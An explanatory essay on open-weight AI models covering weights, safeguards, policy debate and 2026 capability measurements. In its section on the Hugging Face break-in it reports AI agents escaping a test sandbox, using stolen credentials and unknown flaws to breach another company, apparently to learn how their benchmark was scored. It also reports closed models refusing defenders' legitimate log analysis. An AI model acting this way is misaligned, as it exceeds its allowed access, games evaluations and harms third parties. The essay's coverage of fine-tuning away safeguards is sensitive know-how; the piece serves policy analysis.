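# Open-weight AI models: how technical safeguards and enforcement could coexist with open release

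## What is released when a model's weights are open, and what control is lost?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available for anyone to download. People who have the weights can run the model on their own hardware, study it and alter it. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through a service the developer runs, such as a chat app or a programming interface. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models; Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. Since at least 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued about whether to publish the weights of the most capable models. Publishing the weights lets many more people use and examine a model, but the developer loses most of its control over what they do with it, and nobody can reverse the release.

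### Where the weights come from

A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous file of numbers called weights. The program (the model's architecture and the code that runs it) determines the order in which the computer does arithmetic with those weights. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as "learned parameters that overlay the model architecture to produce an output". Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Kimi team's announcement. Even at half a byte per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory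 of a home computer.

These numbers are learned in training, not set by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then changes how it behaves. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a comparatively small set of examples. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers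 and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes that second stage in unusual detail. The company started with its existing base model and rewarded it for correct final answers to mathematics and coding problems. An experimental version trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek used a similar method for safety. It assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", trained a separate scoring model on them, and used that model's scores as a reward. It added general instructions, and the rewards for helpful and harmless answers to them, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement-learning stage.

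A model's learned refusals are stored in the same file as its mathematical ability, so a developer has no separate safety component to lock before releasing the file. Pre-training is the expensive part of building a model, and anyone who receives the weights no longer has to pay for it.

### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are in the weights. The main example is the trained refusal, where the developer fine-tunes the model until it declines to help with, say, making a weapon. Anyone who downloads the model gets these refusals with it.

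Other safeguards are part of the service around the model. The host can screen each request before the model receives it and check each answer before the user sees it. It can also log activity, limit how many requests an account may send, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and close accounts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, content processing and other software. A person who downloads weights receives a model but not the system around it.

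DeepSeek's own safety evaluation treats R1's intrinsic safety separately from the external risk control system around the company's hosted service. Someone who runs R1 on rented machines gets only the intrinsic safety. Whether to add filters is up to them, though a responsible business probably would.

Developers also lose control over the refusals they trained into the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that users who can customise a model can also fine-tune away its safety training. They add that closed models have a related weakness when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, the seller of such a service can inspect the training data, refuse the job or cancel the result.

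### Open weights and open-source AI

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI system comes with four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To provide these freedoms, the developer must release, in addition to the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

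That last requirement does not cover all the training data, and this is the most disputed part of the definition. Critics want developers to release the full training set, because outsiders cannot reproduce the model without it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that much data, such as medical records, is illegal to share, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The definition instead requires developers to share what they lawfully can and describe the rest in detail. One could also object that this is too strict, since most people who want to change a model change its weights, and training a new one from scratch is hardly a modification. Even the compromise is demanding. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, passed. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral,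 Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok failed because of missing components or their legal terms.

Material released beyond the weights is useful for research. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites a study in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and then tracked how the model memorised or forgot it. They could not have run that experiment with only the weights.

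The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source software projects, has backed a finer scale. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates completeness, meaning how many of a model's parts the developer has released, from openness, meaning whether the licences on those parts let people use them freely, a distinction that the word "open" tends to obscure. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes.

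- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** all of that, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- **Class I, Open Science:** all of that, plus a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and weights saved at intermediate points in training.

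A bare weights file does not reach even Class III.

Both standards require that a model be usable for any purpose, so a licence that forbids harmful uses disqualifies it. White and colleagues exclude BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large research collaboration, because its licence restricts use. A developer who prohibits weapons work in the licence therefore gives up the open-source label and gains little protection against misuse, because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

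A developer loses control of a model when it releases the weights, and how much else it releases hardly changes this. OLMo was released with its training data and Llama without it, but neither model can be recalled.

### What the developer can no longer do

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, finds that many standard safety procedures assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. The table shows what remains of four such powers after an open release.

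| Power after launch | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch how people use it | Yes; every request passes through the service | Lost for private copies; a company hosting the model for others may see some use |
| Ban a user | Yes; the developer closes the account | Lost; anyone with a copy can go on using it |
| Repair a fault | Yes, for all users at once | Partly; the developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it |
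| Withdraw the model | Yes | Lost; the developer can remove its own download page, but existing copies keep working |

The middle column describes the powers at their most effective. In practice, users of closed services share passwords and get past filters, and a developer keeps these powers only while its weights stay secret. A thief who copied the weights would have everything a downloader has, and the developer might not have taken the precautions it would take before a planned release. Open release, shown in the right-hand column, can also leave some control in place. Few people own hardware that could run a model of Kimi K3's size, so many will use it through a cloud company. Kapoor and colleagues note that dedicated model hosts know which models they are serving and could cooperate with developers on monitoring. Developers can also choose intermediate arrangements. *The Gradient of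 Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access between total secrecy and full openness.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses the power to withdraw it, and no other control can replace that power. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). This was possible because a known company controlled access to them. A similar order against an open-weight model would reach the developer and perhaps the hosting platforms, the sites that store models for download. It would not reach copies on private drives, whose owners can share them through peer-to-peer networks that have no central operator. Bengio and colleagues still judge that removing a model from the big platforms puts a significant barrier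 in front of many casual bad actors, though a motivated one can find a copy elsewhere.

A developer cannot close a model again after releasing its weights. Keeping the model closed lets the developer release it later, but forgoes whatever good the release would have done in the meantime and does not prevent someone else from publishing a similar model.

Much of the debate therefore concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools, such as web search, already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can each look acceptable but still compound over successive releases into a large increase in total risk.

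### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to manage the problem with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the larger ones for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model nine months after the first. During those months, its staff monitored online forums and worked with four outside institutions. They found people discussing misuse but minimal evidence of anyone doing it, though they conceded that sophisticated criminals and states would be harder to spot. Students at two universities also replicated GPT-2 before the full release, and one group published its version. Meta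 tried a different control in February 2023, when it offered its LLaMA model for download to approved researchers only. Within days the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it, as Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a letter from the US Senate (2023) to Meta's chief executive. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

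Later releases were deliberate and much larger. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights on the hosting platform Hugging Face, along with several smaller models distilled from R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 model on several benchmarks. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In mid-2026 the largest open-weight model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, until Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it with 2.8 trillion, as Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026) reported. K3 is nearly 1,900 times the size of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI had hesitated to publish. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and opened the weights for download on 28 July, according to 36Kr's *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026). During those eleven days Moonshot could still have withdrawn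 the model, because the weights were not yet available to download.

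## What are the arguments for and against open release?

Kimi K3 turned a debate among specialists into a public dispute between companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the model, which came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, had alarmed Silicon Valley, and that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". According to Techdirt (2026), OpenAI and Google signed days later, after their absence had itself become news. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, but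 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his own view in a statement on the company's website on 27 July.

The two sides disagree less than their quarrel suggested, and neither wants a ban. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". They mostly agree about the economic benefits of openness but disagree about whether it makes AI safer.

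### Cost, privacy and control

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so only a few organisations can do it. If one of them publishes its weights, any company with suitable hardware can run the model or sell access to it, and the sellers must compete on price. The letter's signatories conclude that open release makes AI cheaper and lets far more firms build on it. American Action Forum, a US think tank, cites an estimate that moving demand from proprietary to open models could cut average prices by more than 70%, a potential saving of $24.8 billion in 2025. The actual saving would depend on how much of the work open models can take over.

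Running an open-weight model costs money even if its weights are free. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that a large model, unlike a software library, needs continual access to specialised chips and people who can manage them. Dean Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, tried Kimi K3 and found it "very token hungry", meaning that it generated a lot of text, and so used a lot of computing, to finish a task. He was not sure that it was cheap to run.

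The argument from privacy and control has fewer weaknesses. People who run a model on their own machines can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to their work, and go on using the same version if the supplier changes or withdraws it. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) gives examples from the law firm's practice and its wider industry, such as work on classified or legally privileged material, or work that needs an audit trail for a court. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds machines that cannot wait for a distant server to reply, such as search-and-rescue drones.

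But this privacy also protects people who misuse the model, since a developer who cannot see a hospital's patient records cannot see a fraudster's phishing emails either. Control also gives users more work. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it to. The user then has to find and repair the damage, which the supplier would do if the model were closed.

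### Concentrated power and national independence

Many advocates care less about price than about who gets to decide. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Whoever controls the most capable models can decide who uses them and for what.
2. Only a few companies can afford to build such models.
3. Nobody elected those companies, and their good intentions do not make them accountable.
4. Published weights let other people use and change a model without asking permission.
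5. Open release therefore spreads power that would otherwise collect in a few hands.

Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "good intentions are not a governance system". Thinking Machines, a US start-up that publishes its models, warns in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that without strong open models, the knowledge of how to train and deploy AI could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern AI.

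The fourth step is the weak one. Atkinson (2025) disputes that open models break up oligopolies or democratise access, and argues that they can reinforce existing power structures. The hosting problem partly supports this. *If open source is to win, it must go public* notes that running large models currently relies on a small number of providers. Still, customers are better off when several companies sell access to the same model than when one company sells access to a model nobody else has. If one host raises its prices or closes an account, the customer can use the same model elsewhere. Open weights spread power over existing models quite well, but they do much less to spread the power to build new ones.

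Governments without frontier developers at home have a further reason to favor open release, because a country that relies on a foreign company's service can lose it overnight, but no one can take back a model the country has already downloaded. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were withdrawn in June 2026 because Washington had barred foreign nationals from using them, as Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and, according to The Next Web, cited the ban as evidence that nobody could rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. A few months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) had recommended open source to middle powers as a way to build influence. Kaffee, a researcher at Hugging Face, argues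 that the open ecosystem will determine which languages models support well and which cultural assumptions they contain.

This kind of independence has limits. A country can keep a model it has downloaded, but it still depends on foreign developers, today most often Chinese ones, to publish the next one, and usually on foreign chips to run it. Xi Jinping publicly backed open-source AI in July 2026, but Ball is surprised that the Chinese state still permits such capable releases, and it could stop doing so. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, told Scientific American in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that organisations should also be cautious because a model's data and history can remain unclear even when its weights are available.

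Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the think tank Demos, has questioned whether these goals require open release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), she and her colleagues looked for other ways to pursue them. A company could, for instance, share its profits or give the public a say in its rules while keeping its weights private. But the company could later stop doing either, whereas it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

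### Outside scrutiny and the software analogy

Advocates also argue that openness makes AI safer. Outsiders find faults that a developer missed or did not disclose, and some methods of looking for faults require the weights, so a published model should get better scrutiny than a secret one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a San Francisco meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, makes this case. It cites Gemma Scope, a published set of tools that break the internal activity of Google's open Gemma 2 models into parts researchers may be able to interpret. It also notes that testers need the probabilities behind a model's answers to calculate some standard measures of how well it spots harmful content, and that closed services such as GPT-4's did not supply them.

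Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) worry a good deal about open weights, but in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* they credit DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

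One reply is that weights alone do not allow enough scrutiny, which is why the Open Source Initiative also wants the training code and information about the data. Seger's question also applies here, since a developer could give the weights only to selected laboratories. That would serve much of the research, but it would also let the developer choose who examines its model.

The scrutiny argument rests on a comparison with open-source software, which opens the letter. Its signatories recall that programmers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. They say those programmers' successors wrote code that now supports most of the internet, and that its record shows "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, likewise argues that programmers have historically patched flaws in open code faster.

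Flaws in open-weight models are harder to fix than flaws in open-source software. If an open-source web server has a security hole, someone can find the faulty lines in the code and correct them. The maintainers then publish the correction, and every copy whose owner installs it is safe from that attack. Nobody can read through a model's trillions of weights as they would read code, so the cause of a flaw is harder to find, and repairing it usually means more training. The developer also cannot make anyone install the repaired model. Tse and colleagues add that when many applications share a few base models, an unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

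This alone does not defeat the analogy, because nobody can force an update on a web server either, and many owners never install one. It matters more whether the person running the software wants it repaired. A web server's owner is harmed by a security hole and so has a strong reason to fix it. The same is true of someone whose model gives them wrong answers or leaks their data, and for faults like these, open weights may well do as well as open code. But someone who downloaded a model because it will help design a weapon does not want that fault repaired, and the potential victims have no copy to update. This is why the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns against simply applying open-source policy arguments to advanced AI models.

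Hacking tools are a closer comparison to open-weight models than web servers are. Defenders use them to test their own systems and attackers use them to break in, but security researchers publish them anyway. François and colleagues quote CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as explaining that most of the field thinks the benefit to defenders outweighs the help to adversaries, many of whom would get the tools regardless. This reasoning applies to open-weight models only if attackers already have another way to get the capability and defenders can use it about as quickly as attackers can. How far those conditions hold depends on the type of attack.

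### The case for caution

The argument for caution starts from losses of control that advocates of open release do not dispute. Developers cannot recall released weights, monitor private copies, or stop users from removing safeguards. Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and a co-author from Hugging Face, illustrate the recall problem with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an update made the model excessively flattering and outside testers found it encouraging self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

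Some of the harm has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open models the "lifeblood" of open research, but lists not releasing a high-risk system among the strong defences. The Institute's staff know of no method that can guarantee an open model is safe.

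Loss of control justifies caution only if some capabilities let attackers do severe damage faster than defenders can respond. Amodei worries, for example, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic-level weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. Vaccinating a population takes far longer than releasing a software patch, which a company can sometimes do the day it learns of a flaw. If Amodei is right about the capability, wide access to the same model would not put defenders on an equal footing with attackers.

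Masnick thinks Amodei has offered little evidence for this beyond "a bit of fear-mongering". Amodei does present it as a worry, and he says that testing should settle the question. Even some critics of open release think today's models add little danger. Ball, who calls open-weight models "effectively ungovernable", wrote that ones as capable as K3 probably make the world slightly more dangerous, but not noticeably so. He expects that to change as models improve.

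Another objection to withholding weights is that people can still get the capability from other sources. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only makes some people look for it elsewhere. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, most laboratories publishing near-frontier weights are outside Washington's reach and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, so there is "no single kill switch to throw". Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya conclude that keeping weights closed may gain time without changing the long-term outcome.

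Even a delay may be very useful, though. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it is safest for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar ones appear with open weights. He calls this gap a "natural buffer", in which people can find and fix the vulnerabilities the new models can exploit. Lambert opposes heavy-handed rules on open models, partly because they might make governments complacent about this work. His argument is good for software, where a few months can help, but weaker for biology if Amodei is right that a defence takes years.

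### The break-in at Hugging Face

The letter's signatories also dispute that closed models are safe by default. They point out that people can breach or misuse these models, which can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI had provided a strong example three days before the letter.

That July, OpenAI (2026) was testing several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. To measure how dangerous the models could be, it had weakened their refusals and left out the filters that normally block such work. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal server. They exploited an unknown flaw in that server and moved across OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark,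 and used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to get into its production systems. OpenAI at first described this as an attempt to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew whose models were responsible. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first gave the attack logs to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a security team studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. Staff used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending stolen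 passwords or attack data outside the company.

The signatories are right that closed weights did not prevent the break-in and that closed models' refusals hindered the defenders. But the break-in is poor evidence that open release would be safer. OpenAI's models attacked with weakened refusals and no filters, and any competent user can put an open-weight model in the same condition. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it, which it could not have done with a model whose weights were public.

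OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. Had that access been in place a week earlier, it might have solved the problem without open weights. Mishcon de Reya favours such arrangements, with tiered access and real accountability, for professionals whose legitimate work triggers refusals. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

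### Where Amodei and the signatories differ

Amodei accepts most of the letter's economic case. He agrees that open weights expand access, give customers greater control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agrees that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right way to deal with distillation. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

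The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories made the weaker claim that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to AI safety, although they did state flatly that open models "broaden defensive capability". The two sides differ more over timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. Amodei has the better argument, at least where the harm could be severe, because nobody can recall open weights after release. Waiting for harm is a reasonable policy for products that their makers can withdraw.

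In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) reads Amodei's statement as opposing a ban on open models while seeking to ban everything that makes them good. Amodei asks for testing, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Masnick accepts that the chip controls are not aimed at a business model, but he sees the distillation crackdown as a way to hold back cheaper rivals. He thinks it adds nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it. He also warns that mandatory tests can become expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage.

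His argument about distillation is right about misuse, but it doesn't answer Amodei's primary fear, which is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. Amodei wants to stop distillation largely because it helps China catch up. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers say this framing may be correct as US policy, "but it is not a safety argument". The effect of testing on open models would depend on where regulators set the threshold and whether they test a model with its safeguards removed. A model that passes as a filtered service could fail as a download, and the rule would then in effect ban its open release. Amodei would presumably say that this is the purpose of testing it.

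### Commercial interests

Masnick's suspicion that safety talk protects Anthropic's business is common. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which large firms benefit from rules meant to restrain them. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers argue more mildly that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of Anthropic's proposals more easily than a small open-source team, although they regard Amodei's exemption for less capable models as a genuine attempt to address this.

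Companies that support open release have just as much commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia makes the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that use those chips, and Hugging Face's business depends on hosting. When models become cheap, people buy more of the products and services they need to use them. Moonshot had an even more pressing reason to publish its weights. Scientific American reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, explains that open weights let a company like Moonshot reach customers through data centres that others have paid for.

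Motives like these do not make an argument wrong, but they are a reason to pay more attention when people say things that are awkward for their own side. Thinking Machines, which sells its work partly on openness, concedes that bad actors can use published weights. Amodei volunteers that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse, because the people he fears would misuse the models are unlikely to be law-abiding US businesses.

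### Do open weights discourage investment?

Ball's post on Kimi K3 also raised an economic objection to open release, which annoyed many people. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He left out most of the reasoning, but Lambert supplied it. Companies spend enormous sums on frontier models because they expect customers to pay for them. A free model of nearly the same quality limits what they can charge, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors who foresee lower profits also provide less money, so progress at the frontier slows. Ball also predicts that if open models dominate, the state will probably end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism".

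In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) replies to Ball that a good can be free without the state supplying it, and gives open-source software as the standard example. Linux, which is free and does much of what Windows does, became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud industry because companies found other things to charge for. Stout also argues that free substitutes pose little threat to investment if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that if customers switch, they have decided those models are not worth the price.

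He is persuasive about communism but less so about investment. A new model might be well worth its price in the few months before an open rival catches up, but its developer might not recover the training cost in that time. Countries grant patents for roughly this reason. Lambert estimates that K3 cut the lead of the best closed models from six to nine months to three to five. Linux is also an imperfect precedent, because its contributors could build it gradually, while a frontier model requires a huge investment before anyone knows how good it will be.

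Lambert accepts Ball's economic argument but welcomes the result. He thinks slower investment would give people more time to work on the hard problems of new capabilities, while cheap models spread through the rest of the economy. Others also want the option of a slower pace. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Someone who shares their concern could count Ball's objection as a point in favour of open weights. But it would be an odd way to get a slowdown, because nobody would control it and the most capable open models would still go to everyone.

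### Does openness make loss of control more likely?

Most of the arguments so far concern people who misuse a model. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues treat this as a serious danger of frontier AI in general, but they leave it out of their list of risks that openness worsens because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release increases it compared with proprietary release. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the question.

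*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on open models, takes the opposite view. Companies such as Anthropic defend against loss of control partly by training a model to behave well, and anyone who holds the weights can train that behaviour away. One could add that an agent built on a public model could download a new copy of its own weights, while an agent built on a closed model would first have to steal them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither rests on an observed difference between open and closed models. Openness may also reduce the risk, since independent researchers can use the weights to study why models misbehave.

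The break-in at Hugging Face fits the position of Tse and colleagues in one respect, because the escaped agents were running on closed models. But OpenAI could restrict access to its prototype afterwards only because it had never released the weights.

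## How capable are open-weight models, and do they help attackers more than defenders?

Lambert wants a "natural buffer" between a closed model and its open equivalent, which exists only while open models trail closed ones. Several groups measured the gap in 2026, mostly on hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. Most found the best open models four to seven months behind. How much protection that gives depends on how fast defenders can act, and the evidence on that is much patchier.

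### How far behind are open models?

Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving an open model a set of tasks, finding the earlier closed model that did about equally well, and counting the months between the two release dates. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on which tasks they choose.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hacked about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

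The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks testing skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Some suit a novice with a technical background, while the hardest eight require ten or more years of security experience. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty.

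The seven-month figure comes from a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker starts with a foothold in the network and needs 32 steps to finish, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less than those from short tasks, because it has fewer such networks to test on and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has failed to keep track of a long task. The network also has no defenders, which makes every model look more capable than it would against a defended network. On the other hand, AISI did not tune its setup to the open models, though a determined attacker might.

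The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 for either Claude model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. Those totals don't account for how much each model accomplished, and V4-Pro made the least progress. A fairer comparison is the cost per task on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These tasks are bound to be the easier ones. Still, a forty-fold price difference matters to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of targets, and just as much to a small company that wants to check all its own code.

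The Institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers for the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They tested the closed models with the outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores. They combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates question difficulty and test-takers' ability together. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months. It had also matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks.

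An average lag hides large differences between tasks. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
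| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scored near the maximum on the two exams, so they cannot reveal much of a gap, but GLM-5.2 was far behind on the practical work. Claims that open models have "caught up" often rest on tests like those in the first two rows.

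ExploitBench, a benchmark that comes up repeatedly in this debate, tests how well models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it should not. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each step, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

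The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (slightly more than CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2 earlier that month). K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so its score evidently reflects partial credit. The best closed models achieved it on 20 flaws on average. On the multi-step attack "The Last Ones", K3 averaged 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and four publicly available closed models had already completed it.

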